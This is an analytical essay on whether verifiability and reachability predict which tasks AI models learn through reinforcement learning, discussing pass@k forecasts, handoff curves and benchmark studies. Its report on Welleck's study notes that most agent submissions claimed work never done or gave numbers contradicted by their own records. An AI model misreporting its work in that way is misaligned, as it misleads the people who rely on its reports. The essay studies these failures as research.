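Pass@64 predicted well whether a model would improve. All nine versions that started above zero improved, and eight of the nine that started at zero stayed there. The exception was Gemma, which rose from zero to 47.6%. Qu later checked the records and found that, before training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 *training* prompts at least once in 64 samples. Qu gives this count only for Gemma, so we don't know how much better its starting position was than the Qwen models'.

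Pass@64 predicted the size of the improvement less well. Gemma started at zero and finished above both Qwen models that had seen 100 combinations, which started at 18.0% and 7.3%. This is consistent with Clay and colleagues' unequal results on two tasks with similar starting rates.

Testing the skills separately didn't add much either. The models that practised F and then saw 300 combinations almost always failed when asked to carry out G alone, but they sometimes used it correctly within a longer solution. Qu accepts that the experiment doesn't show that such tests improve on a forecast based on complete solutions.

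### What a run of failures can rule out

A run of failures suggests only an upper limit on a model's success rate, which makes Gemma's result less surprising. A model with a success rate of *p* needs about 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. By the same calculation, *k* failures in a row suggest that *p* is below about 3/*k*, since a higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

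| Failed attempts | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

For each of Qu's problems, 64 failures are compatible with a success rate above 4%. All 150 problems together give 9,600 failures, so the average rate was probably below about 0.03%. Gemma's six solved prompts imply at least six successes in 128,000 samples, a rate of at least about 0.005%. At 0.005%, a test of 9,600 samples would find no successes about 64% of the time. The test was too small to reliably detect a rate that low, so its failures don't show that the held-out problems were harder than the training prompts.

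A general problem for the repaired thesis is that a few samples can show that a task is within reach, but showing that it is out of reach can take more attempts than the training run itself. Suppose a developer plans a run of 100,000 attempts at one task. If the success rate is one in 100,000, the run has a 63% chance of at least one success. Ruling out that rate in advance takes about 300,000 failed samples, three times as many as the run.

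The estimate also depends on how the developer samples. If the model always picks its most likely token, all 64 answers to a problem will normally be the same, so pass@64 will be no higher than pass@1. A short token limit can keep the success rate at zero, as it did in one of Verma's runs. The choice of prompts can also change the result, so a developer should sample with the same prompts and settings that the training run will use.

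### Lucky guesses

Pass@*k* can also be too high. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed among them at random would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) looks for signs of guessing in the written reasoning of language models. It flags an attempt as a possible guess if the chance of a correct answer jumps only late in the reasoning. The flagged attempts suggest that pass@*k* scores on AIME 2025 can be greatly inflated.

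*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@*k*, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. But another language model has to judge the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested such judges by inserting errors into solutions. The judges didn't detect the errors reliably, and two of them based their verdicts mostly on whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer, even if both were wrong.

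A lucky guess counts as a success in predicting whether training will get a signal, because the check rewards it like any other pass. The update then makes both the guess and any poor reasoning that led to it more likely. A forecast based on final answers may therefore correctly predict that the reward will rise but be wrong about whether the model will learn the skill.

### Supplying the first steps

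A developer with a correct solution can get more information from the same number of samples. Qu proposes a *handoff curve*, which shows how often the model completes a verified solution when given its first *t* steps. At *t* = 0, this is the ordinary success rate. A large rise over the first few values of *t* suggests that the model can carry out the later steps but struggles to reach them.

The curve could also help estimate success rates that are too low to sample. Suppose a solution has four steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. It then succeeds 10% of the time if given the first three steps, 1% if given two and 0.1% if given one. A developer could see this pattern in a few thousand samples and extrapolate to a success rate of about 0.01% with no steps given. This works only if the steps are similarly difficult. If the solution depends on an unusual idea in the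 first step, the curve will jump there, but it won't show how unlikely the model is to have that idea.

In that case, the developer can calculate the probability that the model writes the first steps word for word, and multiply it by the rate at which the model completes the rest. The product is a lower bound on the model's success rate, often a very low one, because it ignores every other way of writing the same steps.

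### Counting the successes a run can expect

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) uses exact probabilities of this kind to make the most detailed forecast so far. In its text game, a key usually opens a chest, but in 5% of games the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. In the other games the key still fails a fifth of the time by chance, but after two failures the other tool is more likely to work. The researchers trained small models from scratch on 9 million games, so they could control how often those games showed a player switching tools at the right moment.

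Before reinforcement learning, they calculated the probability that a single attempt at each problem would switch in time and win, and from that the chance that a group of attempts would contain at least one such win. Adding up these chances over all the groups in a planned run gives the expected number of successful groups. A run's chance of learning to switch was about one in ten when this number was 10, one in two when it was about 35, and about nine in ten when it was 80.

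The number of groups explains results that the total number of attempts can't. With 102,400 attempts split into groups of 4, the model learned to switch in nine of ten runs, but with groups of 256 it did so in only one of ten. At the larger group size, the attempts cover only 400 problems, of which about 20 have a changed lock, so the model could learn to switch from at most about 20 groups.

A bigger budget also made some tasks learnable. When the training data showed the switch in only one of 232 decisions made after two failures, none of the runs on the normal budget learned to switch. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs did. The curve gives 15.1, but the researchers fitted it to these runs and 380 others, so the close match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

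A usable measure of reachability would probably look like this, because it includes the prior, the method and the budget. The result also suggests that a single success is often too few. But the threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training method. Lower learning rates or a simpler optimiser raised it two- to threefold, and the fitted curve couldn't predict results outside the range of settings it covered. The researchers also knew which action was right, so they could measure its probability even when it was around one in 100,000 and sampling would have missed it. They tried to extend the work to OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pretrained model, but it couldn't play whole games reliably enough.

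### Reach that comes from other tasks

Even a perfect measurement of the model's chance of success on the target task can give the wrong forecast if the model also trains on other tasks. In one of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on one type of obstacle during training. Its probability of switching tools there still rose by 93 percentage points, because training on the other obstacles had taught it a general habit of switching. Similarly, sampling Prakash and Buvanesh's starting model on ten-branch graphs would not have shown that practice on five-branch graphs could lead to success on them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also finds that training on a suitable curriculum often raises pass@*k* at both small and large *k*.

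This matters less for some tasks. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to factual questions and finds that the trained models do much better than the original models with few attempts, but that the gap narrows steadily as the number of attempts approaches 256. The original models could already produce most of the answers that training made easy to recall, if sampled enough times. This is roughly what we would expect, since practising on other questions can help a model recall a fact but can't teach it one it has never seen. Pass@*k* may therefore be a better guide to reachability for recall than for skills that a model can build from simpler ones.

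For those skills, a developer could train briefly on the easier tasks and then measure the chance of success on the target again. In the chest game, 100 steps of training with each problem repeated eight times raised the chance of a winning switch on new problems 2.5-fold. Without repeats, that chance fell by about 30%. A developer can see such a change well before the model succeeds often, but only after training has started.

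## Does "verifiable and reachable" still predict anything?

The repaired thesis is that AI learns a verifiable task early if a first success is within reach. It makes testable predictions if someone estimates, before training begins, how reachable that success is. But if people call a task reachable because a model learned it, the thesis is true by definition.

### Five versions of the claim

| Version | Claim | What would count against it |
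|---|---|---|
| Simple | AI learns verifiable tasks before other tasks. | An easily checked task that AI learns late or never |
| Solvable | AI will solve every verifiable task that is possible to solve. | A task with a known solution that AI hasn't solved by a stated date |
| Reachable | AI first learns the verifiable tasks that it can reach by search from its current prior. | A reachable task that AI learns late, if we can identify reachable tasks without looking at the results |
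| Measured | The same, with the success rate *p* and the number of attempts fixed in advance. | Many tasks that improve despite a low forecast, or fail to improve despite a high one |
| Two-part | A check lets a model improve, and reachability determines when the improvement starts. | A success rate that rises from zero when the model has only failing verdicts to learn from |

The simple version is false as a universal rule. A program can check a path through a graph almost instantly, yet Prakash and Buvanesh's small model never learned the ten-branch graphs when trained only on them. The hidden combination lock is a more extreme case. A defender can weaken the claim to a tendency, which a few counterexamples can't refute. But testing a tendency requires a sample of tasks chosen without regard to the results, and popular benchmarks weren't chosen that way.

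The version of the claim limited to tasks that are "possible to solve" depends on what that phrase means. If it means only that a solution exists, the claim is true but has little to do with AI, because Levin's search would eventually find the solution too. If it means that AI can feasibly solve the task in a reasonable time, we need some way to tell which tasks are feasible before AI solves them.

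This version would predict something if it set a deadline and used problems whose solutions exist but are hidden from the model. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of roughly this kind by Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had already published that technique in a paper the models had never seen, so if the models failed, it would not be because the problem had no solution. The models' best efforts achieved 15% of the technique's performance gains, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

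It still doesn't refute Wei's forecast that AI will solve solvable problems with all five properties within a few years, because those years haven't passed. Testing a training technique also requires training a model with it, which presumably takes much longer than the few seconds Wei allows for a check.

The reachable version adds the missing condition, but only the measured version explains how to recognise it. Suppose a developer plans 100,000 attempts on each of 100 unrelated tasks, and the success rate on each is one in a million. Each task then has a 9.5% chance of at least one success, so we'd expect first successes on about ten of them. If training improved thirty, luck would not be a credible explanation and the forecast would be wrong. It would also be wrong if most tasks with a 1% success rate failed to improve, since each would produce about 1,000 successes.

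Qu's digit-string experiment is a small test of the measured version of the claim. A simple rule was right for 17 of the 18 model versions: a model will improve only if it passes at least once in the samples taken beforehand. A forecast also has to specify everything the model will train on, since practice on related tasks can bring a task within reach. The measured version still predicts something, because it can be wrong and sometimes is.

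The two-part version is closest to how training works, because a policy-gradient update can only reinforce attempts that differ in reward. It would count against this version if making the pass/fail check less noisy, with the same number of attempts, ended a long run of true failures. A learner that opens a visible lock by remembering where it went wrong is not a counterexample, because it learns from more than the pass/fail results. Clay and colleagues' film-line experiment, which changed the starting success rate but not the check, supports the two-part version.

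### How success can define reach

By the end of October 2026, people or AI had solved 17 of the 68 problems on Epoch AI's list of Erdős problems. If we call those 17 reachable and the other 51 unreachable, the rule that solvers succeed on verifiable, reachable problems fits all 68 cases.

The rule would fit just as well if a different 17 problems had been solved. There are about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 17 problems from 68, and relabelling the problems afterwards makes the rule fit any of those choices. It therefore gives no reason to expect one result rather than another.

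A list of success rates measured beforehand does make a testable prediction, because most possible results would contradict it. But it applies only to the model that was tested. GPT-6 Astra's failures on an Erdős problem in September are weak evidence about what a stronger model could do in October.

People can also reason circularly by raising their estimate of a model's success rate only because it later learned the task. Gemma learned Qu's task despite failing every test problem beforehand, but Qu had records of a few successes from before training. Those records were evidence, separate from the later improvement, that Gemma's success rate had been above zero all along.

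Explanations based on prior knowledge need the same care. If Karpathy's chess story from Sequoia's 2026 event is right, the chess data added to GPT-4's pretraining are independent evidence that good play came within its reach. Saying that GPT-4 must have had a better prior for chess because it played better would only restate the result.

### Laws with exceptions

Many scientific laws have unstated exceptions. A metal rod lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, but not if someone is hammering one end in at the same time, so the law is false as a strict rule. If we add "unless something interferes", it may only mean that the rod lengthens as predicted except when it doesn't, which is trivially true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (the Latin means "other things being equal") describes this as the challenge of finding a meaning between falsity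 and triviality.

The philosopher Marc Lange examined the problem in a 1993 article that discusses Carl Hempel's view. Hempel held that a complete law must include the missing condition, as in "everything that is F and P is also G". To predict that something is G, we then have to know that it is both F and P. In the repaired thesis, F means that a task is verifiable, P that it is reachable, and G that AI learns it early.

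We can see whether someone is hammering a rod without measuring how much the rod has grown. Likewise, the thesis still predicts something if we can tell whether a task is reachable without checking whether AI learned it.

Lange's later essay, *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, is more relaxed about such clauses and argues that their meaning isn't hopelessly indeterminate. That seems right for rods, since physicists broadly agree on what counts as interference. AI forecasters have no comparable agreement about reach, so they have more need to state it in numbers. The philosopher Robert Kowalenko uses three studies in human biology to defend a similar approach. He argues that a hedged generalisation can count as a law if the hedge can be replaced with measured conditions from the statistical model behind it. Similarly, the measured version of the thesis replaces "reachable" with *p* and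 a number of attempts.

Evolutionary biology has had a closely related argument about "survival of the fittest". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fitness, opponents of natural selection have long said that biologists define fitness by rates of reproduction. If so, the principle means only that organisms that reproduce more leave more offspring.

Mills and Beatty (1979) reply in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* that fitness is a propensity, an organism's tendency to survive and reproduce in a particular environment. Actual results can differ from it by chance. If identical twins live in the same conditions and one happens to have more children, that twin isn't fitter. Similarly, a run of failed attempts doesn't make a model's success rate zero.

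The blog Evolving Thoughts' *Tautology 5a* points out that "survival of the fittest" yields predictions once someone supplies figures for the fitness of each variant. Without them, it is hard to see how the argument could avoid being circular. Some philosophers go further and argue that Darwin's theory doesn't need the slogan, only the claim that some organisms are fitter than others. The slogan that AI learns verifiable and reachable tasks first may be unnecessary in much the same way, since the predictions would come from estimates of success rates and an account of how training uses them.

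### A published criticism

The published criticism of Wei's thesis that comes closest to this point is a post by the blogger Alperen Keles. Keles argues that if AI gets better at tasks the more verifiable they are, it should completely solve any task with a perfect check. Factoring has one, since multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are right, but Keles doesn't expect a model to learn to factor every number through practice.

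Keles thinks the difficulty is that a wrong answer gives no information about "how wrong" it is. In chess or programming, a learner can compare two attempts and find out which choices helped. Keles therefore changes an earlier slogan, "Verifiability is the Limit", to "Verifiable Progress is the Limit".

Keles's factoring example is weaker than it looks. Keles writes that nobody has found patterns that make factoring essentially better than brute force, but the number field sieve is far faster than trying divisors one by one. A model could also learn to run a factoring program. Keles anticipates this objection and defends the example by narrowing what counts as success, arguing that following an algorithm isn't what people mean by a model getting better at something.

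"Verifiable progress" also seems to be the wrong condition. An AI with a good enough prior can succeed without it. GPT-6 Astra solved one of the Erdős problems in all six attempts, even though Lean's verdict doesn't measure how close a failed proof came to a correct idea. And progress that a program can verify may not lead to success. In one of Clay and colleagues' runs, partial credit raised the average reward to about 0.6, but the model never gave the right answer. Reachability covers both cases because it depends on whether the learner will get to a success, however it gets there.

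Keles also makes a sensible exception for models that discover patterns people have missed. But like Wei's "possible to solve", this exception can explain away counterexamples. If a model did learn to factor large numbers, Keles could say it had found such a pattern.

### Checks and reach together

The two conditions are separate, so there are four kinds of task. For tasks with no automatic check, "success" in this table means work that competent people would accept.

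| | First success within reach | First success out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic check** | *Example:* improving a working solution to a scientific problem. *Prediction:* scores rise quickly and may pass those of experts. | *Example:* ten-branch graphs for a small model. *Prediction:* scores stay at zero until the prior, the tasks or the search method changes. |
| **No automatic check** | *Example:* essay writing learned by imitation. *Prediction:* competent work appears early, and improvement beyond the examples is slower. | *Example:* answering an open research question. *Prediction:* little progress until other training supplies the missing skills. |

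*REE* (Xuan, 2026) gives an example of a task with both advantages. Each of its 100 research problems comes with a starter solution that already works, so an agent has a valid score before it does anything. The agent then has up to 12 hours to raise that score. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the established expert solution on 86% of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. On average, both agents passed the experts within the first two hours.

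The graphs have an equally good check but no starting point. The prediction for that cell is that AI will fail even with a faster or more accurate check, but that suitable practice on related tasks can help. This is what happened when the researchers added five-branch graphs.

Essay writing fits the simple version of the claim poorly. Language models learned to write fluent prose in pretraining by predicting text that people had written, without a verifier to score their essays. A model can therefore reach a first success through imitation before anyone has built a check. Karpathy treats imitation as a weaker substitute for training on a check, but in essay writing imitation came first and produced most of the ability.

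The prediction for the last cell is harder to test, because without a check it is difficult even to notice slow progress. It would still be wrong if models became good at open-ended research without getting better at the tasks that companies train them on.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) proposes a similar two-by-two table for human effort, with novelty in place of reach. In its model, the work left for people on a novel task with a good check is proportional to

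*ν*(1 − *αv*) × *E*

where *E* is the size of the task, *ν* is its novelty, *v* is how verifiable it is and *α* is how well the agent corrects itself. If *ν* is 0.4, *α* is 0.5 and the check is perfect (*v* = 1), the check halves the human work, from 40% of the task to 20%. If *α* is zero, the same perfect check saves nothing. The model gives a reason that applies equally to training, which is that finding out whether an output is correct doesn't tell anyone what the correct output is. It is a framework rather than an experiment, so the numbers in an example like this one are only illustrative.

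Tasks can also move between cells. Kim suggests that an agent can benefit from building its own checks for parts of a problem while it works. If those checks are sound, they make the task more verifiable and break a long search into shorter ones. A single change can then affect both conditions, making it hard to tell afterwards which one mattered.

### Does continuous reward already exclude locks?

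The combination lock lacks the fifth property on Wei's list, continuous reward. Wei says ease of training depends on all five properties, so a defender of the law can fairly say it already implies that locks are hard to learn.

This reply works against anyone who uses a lock to refute Wei's full list. But Wei admits that most benchmarks also use a pass/fail check, and he suggests that developers average the results over many examples. If that average counts as a continuous reward, then a collection of locks has one too and is again a counterexample. If it doesn't count, most of the benchmarks Wei cites as evidence lack one of the properties on his list.

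The word "proportional" also poorly describes how much the fifth property matters. For a 20-step lock, progress reports alone cut the worst case from about a million failures to 20.

To help, a continuous score must also distinguish better attempts from worse ones at the point where the learner starts. In the film-line experiment, edit distance helped three of the models but not the one that never produced the line. Whether a continuous reward helps therefore depends partly on the learner, a factor Wei's list leaves out.

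So the fifth property is best understood as one way of making a task reachable. A strong prior is another, and it can be enough by itself when the check returns only pass or fail.

### Has pretraining made reach less important?

A better defence is that a learner does need a first success, but current models nearly always get one because pretraining has given them some chance of success at most ordinary tasks. Since nearly every task meets this condition, it can't explain why models improve faster in some domains than in others. That difference may now depend on whether results can be checked.

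The arithmetic supports this defence. If the success rate is 50% on one task and 5% on another, the first success takes an average of 2 attempts on one and 20 on the other, and both numbers are negligible in a training run. Differences in reach become decisive only at much lower rates, such as one in a million. If most useful tasks start above 1%, the simple version could work quite well as a rule of thumb.

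*The Verification Horizon* argues that complex candidate solutions are no longer hard for coding agents to generate, and that verifying them reliably has become the harder problem. This seems broadly right for everyday programming. The claim also fits Redwood Research's estimate that models could handle far longer software tasks when the results were easy to check.

But the argument is about coding, for which models have an unusually large amount of training text. Reach still varies a lot in other domains. Mathematics has excellent checks, yet a 7-billion-parameter model failed all eight attempts on 79.2% of the problems in a hard training set. The best models would fail on fewer of those problems, but GPT-6 Astra failed every attempt at 56 of the 61 Erdős problems that Epoch AI had it retry. The defence is plausible for routine work but much less so for research problems.

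*The Verification Horizon* also poses a problem for the thesis it seems to support. It describes every verifier as a stand-in for what people want, and says that training widens the gap between the two. If so, coding is less verifiable than its tests suggest and may become harder to verify as agents improve. The simple version of the thesis would then predict slower progress in coding than in domains whose checks stay more reliable, such as formal proof. If coding keeps pace with those domains, that would be evidence against the simple version.

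Even if the defence is right about current models, the claim holds only for a period in which pretraining has already brought most tasks within reach. It wouldn't have held for the agents that scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### The "growing chasm"

The most direct current evidence for the thesis comes from comparing AI's performance on verifiable tasks with its performance on open-ended ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between the two in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, so they aren't generally sceptical of its abilities.

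Several results from 2026 fit their description. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a test in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Scientists at US national laboratories had supplied an unpublished direction for each follow-up and a list of conditions it had to meet. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that its own records contradicted.

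*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added tasks that require more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of the results. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even though some of their abilities continued to improve exponentially.

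Comparing these results with the 86% in *REE* can't show whether verifiability or reach caused the gap, because the two benchmarks differ in both. Xuan's agents began with a working solution and a score, while Welleck's began with a paper and a direction and had to produce something that met every condition at once.

Owen and Bye's test helps separate them because its target was measurable, like those in *REE*. The agents in *REE* mostly won by adapting or combining established methods. Owen and Bye wanted a technique new to the models, and the models got only 15% of the way. The tests differ in models, budgets and subjects, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests a measurable target isn't enough when the solution is far from what a model already knows.

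Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, give the most detailed account of failure on open-ended work. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each question, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

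The agents did get feedback during the work from AI reviewers, who read their drafts over dozens of rounds and never recommended acceptance. These reviewers also raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they had given up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. The AI reviewers were an imperfect check, but they were right to reject every draft, and the agents couldn't produce one that would pass. The agents' difficulty therefore looks more like a problem of reaching a success than of checking for one.

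A strong defense of the claim is that the agents may lack research judgment because no check for it existed when they were trained. Developers can easily train a model to fix code because they can use tests to reward successes, but they have no equally good reward for abandoning a weak research design. On this view, the missing check partly caused the low success rate, so controlling for *p* hides some of verifiability's effect.

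This is a plausible account of how the two conditions interact over time, but it is incomplete, because imitation also changes what a model can reach, as it did with essays. Published papers may leave out much of a researcher's judgment, since they show the approach that worked and not the ones the researcher dropped. If so, models would lack good examples of that judgment as well as a good way to check it, and these studies don't distinguish between the two.

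Calling the gap "growing" requires evidence from more than one date. Kirgis and colleagues studied two papers in the summer of 2026 using Opus 4.8, and checked one result with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models are older than the best agents in *REE*. The study's results support a large gap at that time but can't show whether it is widening. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests regularly with newer models.

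### What a check adds once *p* is known

Verifiability helps predict learning in a way that the success rate alone doesn't, because two tasks with the same success rate can differ in how well a check recognises success. This difference matters most when successes are rare.

Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and also accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones. The proportion of accepted answers that are actually correct is

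*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With *f* at 1%, the results are:

| Success rate *p* | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0% | 0% |

A check that is nearly perfect for a capable model can mislead a weak one. Suppose the check accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model's success rate, *p*, is 0.1%, about ten of every eleven rewards go to wrong answers. If *p* is zero, all of them do, so an inaccurate check can end a run of zero rewards and raise the score by reinforcing mistakes, while the model learns nothing useful. Verifiability therefore still matters even when *p* is known. As pretraining raises *p*, models should be able to learn from less accurate checks, provided their wrong answers don't also become more convincing.

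Of Wei's five properties, speed and scale determine how many attempts a developer can make, so a forecast based on measurements already includes them in the budget. Continuous reward helps the learner reach a first success. Objective truth and low noise determine whether rewards go to real successes, so a forecaster who knows *p* and the budget still needs to know how accurate the check is.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds a similar separation when language models act as the verifiers. It compares how often models solved various tasks with how much they gained from checking the answers. When a model checked its own work, the gain had essentially no correlation with how often it solved the task. Gains were relatively large on Sudoku and logic puzzles. Checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it, so a model that doesn't know a fact will also struggle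 to spot the error. These checks happen after training, but the results show that a task's success rate doesn't determine how much a check will help.

Theory also supports the value of a check in training. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compare methods that imitate expert solutions with methods that reward a model's own attempts. They prove that if the training data grows too, the advantage of a simple reward-based method grows with the square root of the computing the model may use to answer, so four times the computing would double the advantage. This matches the prediction that skills learned by imitation improve more slowly without a check. But the reward-based method learns from the starting model's own attempts, and it would have nothing to learn from if they all earned the same reward.

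Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* discusses a 2025 finding that seems to count against the two-part version. One family of models improved when its rewards were random. Such rewards contain no information about which answers are right, but they differ within a group of attempts, so GRPO still changes the model. The article's possible explanation is GRPO's *clipping*, a limit on how far an update can change the probability of each token. This limit may favour what the model already tends to do. If so, the training made the model's existing good behaviour more consistent without teaching it anything about the task.

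The two-part version therefore can't mean that every improvement needs an informative check, but it can still mean that reliably steering a model towards success does. Random rewards would presumably do nothing for a model whose existing tendencies were bad.

A check also makes a model more useful after training. If a model succeeds one time in ten, 22 independent attempts have a 90% chance of including a correct answer. A good check lets a user pick it out of the 22 candidates, which would otherwise be hard. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also separates producing an answer from checking it, but in terms of money. In its model, people can safely automate a task only if the AI costs less than a worker's wage and checking its output costs less than some limit.

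Filtering answers with a program may explain part of the pattern that made the thesis popular. A model could be equally good at two tasks but look more capable at the one whose answers a program can filter, because users rarely see its failures there. Some of the apparent lead of verifiable tasks would then come from how people use models rather than from training.
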